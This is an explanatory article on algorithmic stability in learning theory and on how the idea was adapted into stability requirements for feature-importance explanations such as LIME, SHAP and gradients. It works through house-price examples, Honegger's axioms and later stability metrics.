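# Algorithmic stability and the stability of feature-importance explanations

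## What is algorithmic stability, and what is a feature-importance explanation?

A learning procedure is algorithmically stable if a small change in its training data changes the resulting predictions only a little. Learning theorists use this property to show that a model will do about as well on new cases as it did on the cases it learned from. A feature-importance explanation, or attribution, assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. Since 2018 researchers have asked for a kind of stability in these explanations too, in which similar cases receive similar explanations.

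Suppose a firm wants to predict house prices. It has records of past sales, each listing a house's feature values (floor area, location and so on) and the price paid. These records form the training set. A learning algorithm takes the whole training set and returns a prediction function, or model. The prediction function takes an instance, which is one house's feature values, and returns a price.

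The word "input" can mean the training set, which is the input of the learning algorithm, or an instance, which is the input of the prediction function. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002), the standard reference on the subject, uses the word both ways. It presents its approach as sensitivity analysis, the study of how much variation in a system's input can influence its output. The system here is the learning algorithm, so the analysis alters the training set and examines how the learned function changes. Two pages later, the paper uses "input space" for the set of possible instances. The claim that "a small change in the input produces a small change in the output" can therefore be about training or about a finished model, and neither version implies the other.

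### Uniform stability

A loss function scores a prediction against the true value, with 0 for a perfect prediction and larger numbers for worse ones. The training error is the average loss over the m examples in the training set. The true error is the average loss over fresh examples from the same source. The firm cares about the true error but cannot observe it. The training error is usually lower than the true error, because the algorithm chose its function using those same training examples. A generalisation bound limits how much lower it can be.

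Bousquet and Elisseeff get such a bound from the following condition. Write S for the training set, S∖i for the same set without its i-th example, and A_S for the function that algorithm A returns when trained on S. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

$$|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S\setminus i}, z)| \le \beta \quad \text{for every } S, \text{ every } i \text{ and every } z,$$

where ℓ is the loss and z is any instance with its label. In words: remove any one example from any training set, and the loss at any point whatever moves by at most β. Many later authors replace an example where Bousquet and Elisseeff remove one. Replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm with stability β under removal has stability at most 2β under replacement.

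This is a demanding, worst-case condition. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define weaker versions, such as hypothesis stability, which limits only the average change in loss over random training sets and test points. For example, the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an instance by a vote among the k closest training examples, has hypothesis stability that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. But its uniform stability (measured by absolute loss on the share of votes) is trivial, because in the worst case removing one example can change the vote as much as the range of values allows.

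A classifier that outputs only labels has the same problem. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, β can only be 0 or 1, and 0 means that the algorithm's errors never change. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, add the case of a learner that picks, from a finite list of classifiers, the one with the fewest training errors. For some training sets, two classifiers are so nearly tied that one example decides which is picked, and the loss on some input then jumps by an amount that does not shrink as m grows. They conclude that the uniform condition is too restrictive and work with versions that allow rare exceptions.

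Regularised methods do satisfy it. These minimise the training error plus a penalty, λ times a measure of the function's complexity, and the penalty keeps any single example from pulling the solution far. For a large family of them, which includes support vector machines (without the usual constant term) and ridge-type regression, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove

$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda m},$$

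where σ limits how fast the loss can change as the prediction changes and κ limits the size of the instances as the method measures them. More data and a heavier penalty both make β smaller. (The same proof limits how far the fitted function itself moves, which bears on what happens to explanations after retraining.)

### The bound of 2002

For an algorithm with uniform stability β and a loss that always lies between 0 and M, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set,

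$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here R is the true error and R_emp is the training error. The bound requires that the training examples be drawn independently from one distribution and that their order not affect the algorithm's output.

The term 2β bounds the average gap between the true error and the training error. A training example differs from a fresh one only in that the algorithm saw it, and swapping the two takes one removal and one addition, each of which changes the loss by at most β. The last term accounts for how far the gap for a particular sample may exceed that average. Replacing one training example changes the true error by at most 2β and the training error by at most 2β + M/m, where M/m comes from the replaced example's own entry in the average. The gap therefore changes by at most 4β + M/m. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard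 result in probability, implies that a quantity computed from m independent draws is likely to be close to its average when no single draw can change it much. Applying the inequality with the bound 4β + M/m and a failure probability of δ gives the square-root term.

If M = 1, m = 10,000, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, then 2β is 0.0002, the bracket is 4 + 1 = 5, and the square root is about 0.0122, so the gap is at most about 0.061. (With σ = κ = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.5 guarantees this β.) A model with a training error of 0.10 therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error of no more than about 0.161. An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same function would have β = 0, but its bound on the gap would still be about 0.012 because the sample is random. The other 0.049 comes from allowing the learned function to depend on the training examples.

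The formula is useful only when β shrinks about as fast as 1/m. With β = 0.01, which is 1/√m here, the bracket grows to 401 and the bound on the gap to 4.9, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. This matters because in common convex learning problems, the best balance between fitting the data and staying stable puts β at about 1/√m, as Feldman and Vondrák (2019) note in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. They reduced the bound's stability term from a multiple of β√m to β times logarithmic factors. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) removed the remaining dependence on log m in an August 2026 preprint, *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. In another preprint from that month, *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) constructs a learner whose gap is as large as the new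 bound permits, up to constant factors. If both proofs hold up, uniform stability and a bounded loss are not enough on their own to prove a better bound.

The constants in the new result are not small, and the 2002 formula is still tighter in the worked case above. The new formula is tighter with more data. For a million examples and β = 0.001, the old formula gives 4.9 and the new one, with its explicit constants, gives about 0.54.

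The idea is older than 2002. Kutin and Niyogi credit it to Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner, whose 1979 paper, *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, contains the central step. Devroye and Wagner estimate a classifier's error by leaving out each of n examples in turn and predicting its label from the rest. They show that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that dropping one example changes the decision on a new case. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, trace the approach to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974.

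### The Lipschitz constant

None of this concerns what a finished model does when the instance changes. For that, mathematicians use the Lipschitz constant. Fix a function f and compare its values at two points x and x′. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that any such pair produces:

$$L = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

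One can take the supremum over all pairs of points, or only over pairs within a neighbourhood, which is the set of instances close to a given instance.

A deliberately crude house-price model makes this concrete. Let s be floor area above the average, in steps of ten square metres, and let q be the location's score above the average, in points. The model's price, in thousands, is

$$f(s, q) = 200 + 10s + 10sq.$$

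An average house (s = 0, q = 0) has a predicted price of 200 thousand, and a house with s = 2 and q = 3 has a predicted price of 280 thousand. Over all possible houses, this function has no finite Lipschitz constant, because extra floor area adds more and more to the price as the location improves. Within a distance of 1 from the house at (2, 3), the constant is about 54.7, so the predicted prices of any two houses in that circle differ by at most about 54.7 thousand per unit of distance between them.

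A small β does not imply a small Lipschitz constant, nor the reverse. An algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the same oscillating function has β = 0, but that function's Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large. Another algorithm might predict, for every instance, the largest label in its training set. Every function it returns is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Yet if one example has label 1 and all the others have label 0, removing that example changes every prediction from 1 to 0. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the definition of uniform stability favours no particular form of function.

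The two notions are easy to confuse because the 2002 paper also uses Lipschitz conditions. The σ in the bound on β is a Lipschitz constant, but it limits how much the loss can change when the prediction for a fixed instance changes.

### Three ways to attribute a prediction

An explanation method takes a model and an instance and returns an attribution. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives an example of the kind of statement users want: a house's above-average size raised its predicted price by 50,000, and its excellent location raised it by another 30,000. Such numbers are uncontroversial for a model that simply adds up its features. But the crude model above includes the product sq, so part of the price belongs to size and location jointly, and methods differ in how they divide it.

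The gradient is the vector of the model's slopes at the instance, one per feature. At the house (2, 3), the slope in s is 10 + 10q = 40 and the slope in q is 10s = 20, so a small increase in floor area raises the price at a rate of 40 thousand per step, and a small increase in location score raises it at 20 thousand per point. The gradient does not measure how much the house's current size and location contribute to its price. Where the model is flat, the gradient is zero even if a feature contributed a lot to the prediction.

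LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near the instance with a simple one. It generates many altered copies of the instance, gets the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and fits a linear function to the weighted results. The coefficients are the explanation. In the version for text and images, copies are altered by switching features off, and the same can be done in the house model by resetting a feature to its average. This gives four versions of the house, with predicted prices of 280 with both features kept, 220 with size alone, 200 with location alone, and 200 with neither. If the original has weight 1, the two half-altered copies weight 1/2 and the fully altered copy weight 1/4, the best linear fit assigns 60 to size and 40 to location. With equal weights for all four, it assigns 50 and 30. The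 two explanations differ only because the user changed what counts as close. In practice there are usually too many possible copies to try them all, so LIME draws them at random, and two runs can give different explanations.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For each feature, SHAP asks how much the prediction changes when that feature joins a subset of the others, and averages the answer over all subsets. With d features, and v(T) for the expected prediction when only the features in T are known, feature i receives

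$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

Weighting by these fractions is the same as averaging over every order in which the features could be added. In the house example, suppose an unknown feature takes its average value. If size is added before location, size raises the prediction by 20 (from 200 to 220), and location then raises it by 60. If location is added before size, location changes nothing, and size then raises the prediction by 80. The value for size is the average of 20 and 80, which is 50, and the value for location is the average of 60 and 0, which is 30. With twenty features, each one requires considering 524,288 subsets, so practical versions of SHAP approximate the sum or exploit the structure of the model.

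The SHAP numbers add up to 80, the difference between the predicted price of 280 and the average house's 200. This property, called completeness, means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus a fixed reference value. Shapley values always have it, but the other methods do not have it in this example.

| Method | Size | Location | Sum (280 − 200 = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40 | 20 | 60 |
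| Gradient times distance from the average | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| LIME, with the unequal weights above | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| SHAP | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Completeness fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the features. An explanation that gave all 80 to size and nothing to location would also be complete, as would one that gave 200 to size and −120 to location.

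## How did a property of learning algorithms become a demand on explanations?

Anyone choosing between LIME and SHAP therefore needs some test besides completeness. In 2018 the usual way was to show people several explanations and ask them questions. Honegger, who was writing a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with a German data science company, wanted a test that needed no human subjects. He proposed three axioms for methods that return feature importances:

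- Identity: identical objects must have identical explanations.
- Separability: non-identical objects cannot have identical explanations.
- Stability: similar objects must have similar explanations.

An object here is an instance together with the model's prediction for it. He bases the axioms on human intuition and considers them necessary but not sufficient for an interpretable explanation. He scores a method by how often it complies with them, so a few violations do not disqualify it.

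The identity axiom requires a method to give the same explanation every time it is run on the same input, and it counts any difference, however small, as a failure. LIME fails because it samples randomly, and Honegger does not accept fixing the random seed as a remedy. He argues that a method with a random element cannot possibly be accurate. That goes too far, because an average over enough random draws can come arbitrarily close to the exact value.

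Separability has a known exception. Two card transactions that differ only in the weather should get the same explanation if the weather has no effect on the model's fraud prediction. Honegger recognises this, so he assumes that the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs. This assumption is not enough. In the crude house-price model, f(s, q) = 200 + 10s + 10sq, every house of average size (s = 0) has a predicted price of 200 thousand, whatever its location. SHAP gives all these houses 0 for size and 0 for location, which is sensible because their predicted prices are the same as the average house's. Different houses therefore get identical explanations, even though the model uses both features.

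### From training sets to houses

Honegger writes that algorithmic stability inspired the stability axiom. He correctly describes the original notion as concerning perturbed training data, then "similarly" defines an explanation method as stable if it returns similar explanations for slightly different objects. For example, if two houses have nearly the same features and the model predicts prices of 500,000 and 501,000, their feature importances should also be nearly the same.

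The definition of stability for explanations replaces the learning algorithm with an explanation method, the training set with an instance, and a prediction with an attribution. The model, which used to change, is now fixed, and nothing in the new definition concerns learning. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) stay closer to the original definition and examine whether an explanation survives a change in the training data.

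Honegger cites *Perturbation Analysis of Optimization Problems* by Bonnans and Shapiro (2000) for the original notion, under the date of its 2013 softcover edition, rather than Bousquet and Elisseeff or any other work on generalisation. The book is about continuous optimisation. It examines how the optimal value and optimal solutions of a constrained minimisation problem change with a parameter u, on which both the objective and the constraints depend. The value and the solutions can behave very differently. For example, suppose we minimise ux over all x between −1 and 1. As u goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the optimal value stays between −0.01 and 0, but the solution jumps from −1 to 1.

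Perturbation analysis is linked to algorithmic stability because training a regularised model is an optimisation problem of this kind, with the training set as the parameter and the fitted function as the solution. The bound on β for regularised methods rests on a proof that the solution changes little when one training example is removed. Getting from there to the true error requires a statistical argument that perturbation analysis alone does not provide.

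The book arguably suits the adapted notion better than the original one. LIME also solves an optimisation problem, since it fits a linear function to weighted predictions around an instance. If we treat the instance as the parameter and the coefficients as the solution, whether similar houses get similar LIME explanations is a question in perturbation analysis. Honegger does not pursue this connection, and his formal definitions take a different approach.

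In the same year, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, arrived at the same demand, but they called it robustness and based it on the Lipschitz constant. They measure it only within a neighbourhood, because they see no reason to expect uniform explanations for very distant inputs. They argue that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point, and that someone who wants to use it as a simple local substitute for the model needs it not to change when the input changes slightly.

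Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) list stability among the properties of a good explanation, again for similar instances and a fixed model. They allow the explanation to change if a slight change in the features strongly changes the prediction. Honegger's version partly allows for this because his objects include the prediction, so two houses with similar features and very different predicted prices count as further apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. For someone debugging a model, an explanation should probably include erratic influences along with the rest. For someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data, they suggest that explanations may need to be even more stable than the model.

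### Ranking every pair of houses

Honegger gives the stability axiom one formal version for regression, where the model predicts a number, and another for classification. The regression version starts from two tables of distances. D_Z holds the distance between every pair of objects, and D_E holds the distance between every pair of explanations. Column j of D_Z therefore lists how far every object is from object j, and column j of D_E does the same for the explanations. The axiom is

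$$\rho_j = \rho(D_{Z_j}, D_{E_j}) > 0 \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two lists put their entries in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In practice one picks a house, ranks all the others by how much they resemble it, ranks them again by how much their explanations resemble its explanation, and checks that the two rankings agree more than they disagree.

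This ranks all pairs, near and far alike, and near pairs are a tiny minority. Suppose a house has n others to compare with. Its k nearest neighbours get the k most distant explanations, and everything else stays in perfect order. If there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6k(n-k)}{n^2-1}.$$

With n = 5,354, as in the experiment below, and k = 10, the correlation comes to 0.99. The method gets a nearly perfect score for a house even though the ten houses most similar to it have the ten least similar explanations. The correlation remains positive until k passes 1,131, about a fifth of the data set. Distant pairs, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately leave out, determine the result in this formula.

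Because ranks also do not record how large the changes are, the axiom requires only that an explanation tend to move further when the house changes more. It sets no limit on how far the explanation may move when the house changes slightly, since multiplying every explanation by a thousand changes no ranking.

That last requirement is an addition. Honegger wants the converse of stability as well: the more two objects differ, the more their explanations should differ, so a house at twice the price of another should have a substantially different explanation. Algorithmic stability has no such clause, and an algorithm that ignores its data gets the best possible β. The converse does useful work here, because without it a method that returned the same vector for every house would be perfectly stable. (Under the rank version all its explanation distances are tied, and the correlation is undefined.)

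It can also count against a reasonable explanation. In the crude model, the average house is at (0, 0). A house of average size whose location scores three points better is at a distance of 3 from it, and a house one step larger in an average location is at a distance of 1. SHAP gives the better-located house the same explanation as the average one and gives the larger house 10 for size, so the more distant house has the closer explanation. Adding the predicted price, in thousands, to the distance calculation reverses the order of the distances, which become 3 and about 10. Honegger does not state which distance he used between houses.

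His regression experiment used sale prices for more than 21,000 homes in King County, the area around Seattle, from May 2014 to May 2015. He trained a boosted-tree model (an ensemble of decision trees, each correcting the ones before it) on sixteen features. On the test set, it accounted for 89% of the variation in prices. Its root-mean-square error was about $120,000, compared with an average price of about $541,000. He explained its predictions for 5,355 homes with LIME and a version of SHAP built for tree models.

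| Houses | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: share of houses that comply | 0% | 100% |
| Separability: violations among 28,670,670 comparisons | 134 | 28 |
| Stability: share of houses with positive correlation | 99.93% | 100% |
| Lowest correlation | −0.009 | 0.169 |
| Mean correlation | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Highest correlation | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The pass rates for stability hardly distinguish the methods. LIME fails for four houses, and their correlations are all just below zero (the lowest is −0.009). Honegger recognises that the percentages are not very informative and compares the correlations themselves, where SHAP does clearly better.

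Part of that lead may come from sampling noise in LIME rather than from how the methods treat similar houses. This noise adds to the distance between any two LIME explanations, which makes a ranking based on those distances less reliable. A method could respond to small changes in a house exactly as SHAP does and still score lower because its explanations vary randomly between runs. Averaging many LIME runs for each house before computing the distances would help separate the two effects, but the experiment does not do this.

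Honegger concludes that SHAP's explanations should generally be more accurate and easier to understand. He notes that a user study by Lundberg and Lee, who proposed SHAP, also favoured it. His own work used correlations to compare explanations only with each other and with the objects, and he lists the lack of a test with real people as a limitation.

### One cluster for each class

A classifier predicts one of a few classes, and Honegger rewrites the stability axiom for that case:

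$$p(x_a) = \lambda_i = p(x_b) \;\Longrightarrow\; c(\varepsilon_a) = \bar{c}_i = c(\varepsilon_b).$$

Here p(x) is the predicted class of instance x, ε is its explanation, and c is a procedure that sorts the explanations into as many clusters as there are classes. If two instances have the same predicted class, their explanations must be in the same cluster. He reasons that members of a cluster resemble each other.

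The axiom now uses the instances' features only through the predicted class, so it requires similar explanations for any two instances of the same class, however different they are. A method that returned one fixed vector for each class would satisfy it perfectly. A model might predict that two machines will lose the same component, one because it vibrates abnormally and the other because of its age. A faithful explanation would give different reasons for the two, and if the clustering then separates them, the result counts as a failure under the axiom. Yet two almost identical machines on opposite sides of the class boundary need not have similar explanations.

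The data for this version were hourly records from a hundred machines over a year. The nineteen features include voltage, rotation, pressure, vibration, recent error messages and age. The classes are "no failure" and failure of each of four components. Honegger explained a boosted-tree model on 218,115 instances and a small neural network on 5,456. The second sample is small because the general-purpose version of SHAP was slow, taking more than two weeks on three virtual machines to produce the explanations.

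He compares a class with its cluster using Jaccard similarity, the number of instances in both divided by the number in at least one. He clusters the neural network's explanations in two ways. K-means assigns each explanation to the nearest of several centres and then moves the centres. Hierarchical clustering starts with each explanation in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups.

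| Agreement between class and cluster, neural network | LIME, k-means | LIME, hierarchical | SHAP, k-means | SHAP, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Component 1 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Component 2 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Component 3 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Component 4 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For component 3, LIME's agreement is 0.94 with one clustering procedure and 0.53 with the other. The model is the same in both columns, so a large part of the score reflects the choice of clustering. "No failure" is also hundreds of times more common than any failure, so a sample of 5,456 has at most a few dozen instances of each failure type. The score can change a lot if a few of them switch groups.

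Honegger also gives k-means an advantage by placing its initial centres at the average explanation of each predicted class, so the class labels help to build the clusters that he then compares with the classes. The hierarchical procedure does not use the labels in this way, but he did change its rule for merging groups. His preferred rule, single linkage, put nearly all the explanations into one cluster and gave four others a cluster each, so he replaced it with Ward's method, which merges groups in a way that keeps the variance within them low.

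He takes the steadiness of SHAP's scores as a further sign that SHAP is stable. The scores do suggest that SHAP's explanations for different classes form well-separated groups, which either procedure can find. This separation is useful to know about, but it is a different property from giving similar explanations to neighbouring instances.

With the boosted trees, by contrast, LIME violates the stability axiom less often overall, 164 times to SHAP's 316. LIME does slightly better on the huge "no failure" class, and SHAP does better on all four failure classes. Honegger gives more weight to the failures, which is defensible for someone who maintains machines, but which method does better overall depends on how the cases are weighted.

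In the same run, LIME violated separability by giving duplicate explanations in 22,163 of the 218,115 cases, or about 10%. (The thesis gives 11% because it divides the violations by the compliant cases instead of the total.) The duplicates are strange because LIME's explanations of a single instance differ from run to run. Neither method produced duplicates in the small neural-network sample, and Honegger suspects that duplicates increase as the number of explanations grows. But the two runs used different models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of sample size.

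### What later surveys kept

Later authors mostly repeated the sentence about similar objects and omitted the formulas. Carvalho and colleagues did so in a 2019 survey of interpretability. In describing the axiom's origin, they also changed Honegger's reference to slight perturbations in the "training data" to "input data". With that change, algorithmic stability seems to describe how a finished model responds to different instances, and the stability of explanations looks like its natural extension.

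The survey also gives a fuller definition of stability, which follows Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec and keeps their exception for strongly changed predictions. *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations* (Gawantka, Just and colleagues, 2024) quotes it at length, including the remark that high stability is always desirable. That remark is hard to accept as it stands, because an explanation that never changes is as stable as possible but useless for telling one prediction from another.

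Gawantka and colleagues compare the terms used in several papers. Löfström and colleagues (2022) keep the names "identity" and "separability". Nauta and colleagues (2023) use "consistency" for the demand that identical inputs get identical explanations, and "continuity" for the demand that similar inputs get similar explanations. Gawantka and colleagues point out that "input" in these definitions can cover the model as well as the instance, and the word had much the same ambiguity in 2002. In 2022 they used "stability" for getting the same result from repeated runs, but they now prefer "reliability" for that.

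They hypothesise, more narrowly, that a highly stable explanation changes little when *unimportant* features change slightly. This would exempt small changes in important features. Their formal definition lacks this restriction and compares the instance with everything in its neighbourhood. The terminology was still changing in 2026, when *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* described separability as a relation between features within one explanation. It holds when the features the explanation selects as relevant stand clearly apart from the rest.

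The requirement that most surveys repeat is closer to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's neighbourhood condition than to anything Honegger computed.

### Is there a theorem for explanations?

| | Algorithmic stability (uniform) | Honegger, regression version | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One example in the training set | The instance, to any other in the data set | The instance, within a neighbourhood |
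| What stays fixed | The learning algorithm and the test point | The model and the explanation method | The model and the explanation method |
| What one compares | The loss before and after | Explanations | Explanations |
| Measure of change | Largest change in loss, β | Agreement between two rankings | Largest ratio of change in explanation to change in instance |
| Must large changes have large effects? | No | Yes | No |
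| Theorem | A bound on the true error | None | None for explanation methods in general |

The bound on the true error starts from the training error, which the firm can compute because it knows the prices at which the houses in its records sold. For explanations, there are no known correct attributions to compare against, so nobody can compute the average error of a set of attributions and then ask how close it is to the error on new instances.

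One can still write down what stability would add if correct attributions existed. Let g(x) be the correct attribution for instance x and e(x) the one that the method returns. If e and g have Lipschitz constants L_e and L_g in the neighbourhood of x, then for any x′ in that neighbourhood

$$\lVert e(x') - g(x') \rVert \le \lVert e(x) - g(x) \rVert + (L_e + L_g)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

An explanation that is nearly right for one house is then nearly right for similar houses. This result is modest because it requires the error at x, which is the missing quantity, and requires the correct attributions to change slowly, which depends on the model and not on the explanation method. It doesn't help if the explanation is badly wrong at x. The ranking version doesn't guarantee even this much, because it doesn't limit how much the attributions can change.

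For gradients there is a proper theorem, and it backs the second argument of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, that a stable explanation can stand in for the model close by. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L within a distance r of x, then a standard result in calculus bounds the error of using it to predict how the model behaves there:

$$|f(x') - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x)| \le \frac{L r^2}{2}.$$

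In the crude house-price model, L is 10, so for any house within a distance of 1 from the one at (2, 3), the slopes of 40 and 20 give the model's price to within 5 thousand. A smaller L, which means more stable slopes, would guarantee a smaller error.

But the theorem depends on the gradient being the model's true slope at x. A method that returned zeros for every house would have L = 0, but using those zeros as the gradient would give an estimate of 280 thousand for the house at (3, 3), where the model's output is 320 thousand. The bound also does not apply to LIME's coefficients or SHAP's values, because they are not the model's true slope at x.

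The 2002 bound also gives a target for β, which should decrease at a rate of about 1/m. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no equivalent target for the Lipschitz constant of an explanation. They write that no single value is ideal and that a reasonable value depends on the application, and they use the constant only to compare methods.

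## How is the stability of explanations measured?

To estimate that constant, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search the neighbourhood of an instance for the point where the explanation changes most for the distance moved. Write e(x) for the explanation of instance x and N(x) for the set of instances within a distance ε of it. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}.$$

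A low value means that the search found no nearby instance with a very different explanation, which Honegger's rank correlation cannot show.

Finding the maximum is difficult because most explanation methods provide no gradient to guide the search, and every trial point requires running the method again. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial point based on earlier results. They set ε to 0.1 and allow 200 trials per instance, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because these are slower. The search can miss the worst point, so the result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

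If the features are categories, a slightly altered instance may not correspond to anything real, so they take the maximum over actual test instances within ε. They apply this version to COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, using about 600 test instances and a logistic regression model.

Most of the methods tested were unstable. On a synthetic dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On images of handwritten digits, added noise barely changed the predicted probability but greatly changed LIME's explanations. An image classifier gave the label "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph and 0.7307 for an altered copy that looks almost the same, but the saliency maps for the two images, which show the size of the gradient at each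 pixel, were very different.

They conclude that methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, are less stable than methods that use its gradients. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP strengthens this conclusion, since a search with fewer trials tends to find a smaller maximum. However, random sampling weakens the conclusion because it adds noise to the explanations. If two LIME runs on the same instance differ by 0.02, that noise alone gives a ratio of about 20 for a neighbour at a distance of 0.001, even if LIME treats the two instances alike. A search for large ratios will tend to find such points.

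The estimate is unitless, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe it, only if explanations and instances are on the same scale. In the house-price example, quoting prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies every ratio by 1,000. Gradients are in thousands of dollars per unit of a feature and SHAP values are in thousands of dollars, so their ratios have different units and are not strictly comparable.

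### Maximum and average sensitivity

The ratio can also be infinite. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one, so the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two instances 0.001 apart on either side of the jump give a ratio of 1,000, and closer pairs give larger ratios without limit. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is

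$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert e(x') - e(x) \rVert.$$

The score is 1 for the single ReLU unit, however close the two instances are. It is finite whenever the attributions are bounded, and it never exceeds r times the largest Lipschitz ratio in the same neighbourhood. But because the score is not divided by the distance between instances, two scores are comparable only if they use the same radius.

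*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes max-sensitivity as a popular measure. Researchers typically estimate it by sampling a fixed number of small perturbations and taking the largest change in the explanation. This estimate is a lower bound on the true maximum. If the explanation goes badly wrong in 1% of the neighbourhood, 50 random draws will miss that part about 61% of the time.

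Yeh and colleagues used max-sensitivity to test SmoothGrad, which averages an explanation over many noisy copies of the instance. On handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23. For the gradient multiplied by the image, it fell from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet photographs but stayed at 1.15 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. Because an explanation that never changes has a perfect max-sensitivity of 0, they also report infidelity, the mean squared error from using the explanation to predict how larger perturbations change the output. Smoothing also lowered the infidelity of the plain gradient on digits, from 4.12 to 1.84.

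Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define an average version as well:

$$\int_{z \in N_r(x)} D\bigl(e(x), e(z)\bigr)\, P_x(z)\, dz,$$

where D is a distance between explanations and P_x weights the neighbours z. If an explanation moves by 0.01 for 99 neighbours and by 1 for the hundredth, max-sensitivity is 1 and average sensitivity is about 0.02. The average suits someone who wants to know how the method usually behaves. The maximum is more useful to someone worried about a person deliberately looking for the hundredth case. A third option, explainer astuteness, which *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) uses, is the probability that a nearby pair keeps its ratio below a chosen limit.

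Bhatt and colleagues treat as neighbours only data points within radius r that have the same prediction as x. An explanation that changes along with the predicted class therefore does not count against the method. An unusual instance may have no such neighbours, in which case the stability of its explanation cannot be measured.

### Dividing by a change in the model

A model can predict the same class for two instances but process them differently. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, illustrate this with a small neural network that separates two classes of points in a plane. They perturb an instance slightly and keep only the copies with the same predicted class. For some of these copies, the values inside the network are far from those of the original and resemble those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should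 describe what the model does, so it should change when the model's behaviour changes. The Lipschitz ratio counts any such change as instability because it compares the change in the explanation only with the distance between the inputs.

They propose three measures with the same numerator:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert_p}{\max\bigl(\Delta(x, x'),\, \varepsilon_{\min}\bigr)}.$$

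The division by e(x) is feature by feature, so the numerator is a relative change, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The measures differ in Δ:

- Relative input stability uses the relative change in the instance, ‖(x − x′)/x‖.
- Relative representation stability uses the relative change in the model's internal values, such as the outputs of a hidden layer.
- Relative output stability uses the absolute change in the model's output scores before it turns them into a class. It suits models whose inner workings are unavailable.

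Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. The relative numerator makes methods with very different scales comparable, but it exaggerates small changes in attributions close to zero. A feature whose attribution rises from 0.001 to 0.01 contributes a relative change of 9, even though the difference would not matter to someone reading the explanation. The output version also still depends on the scale of the model's outputs. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged but cuts the measured instability of a gradient explanation to a tenth, as long as the denominator stays above its minimum, ε_min.

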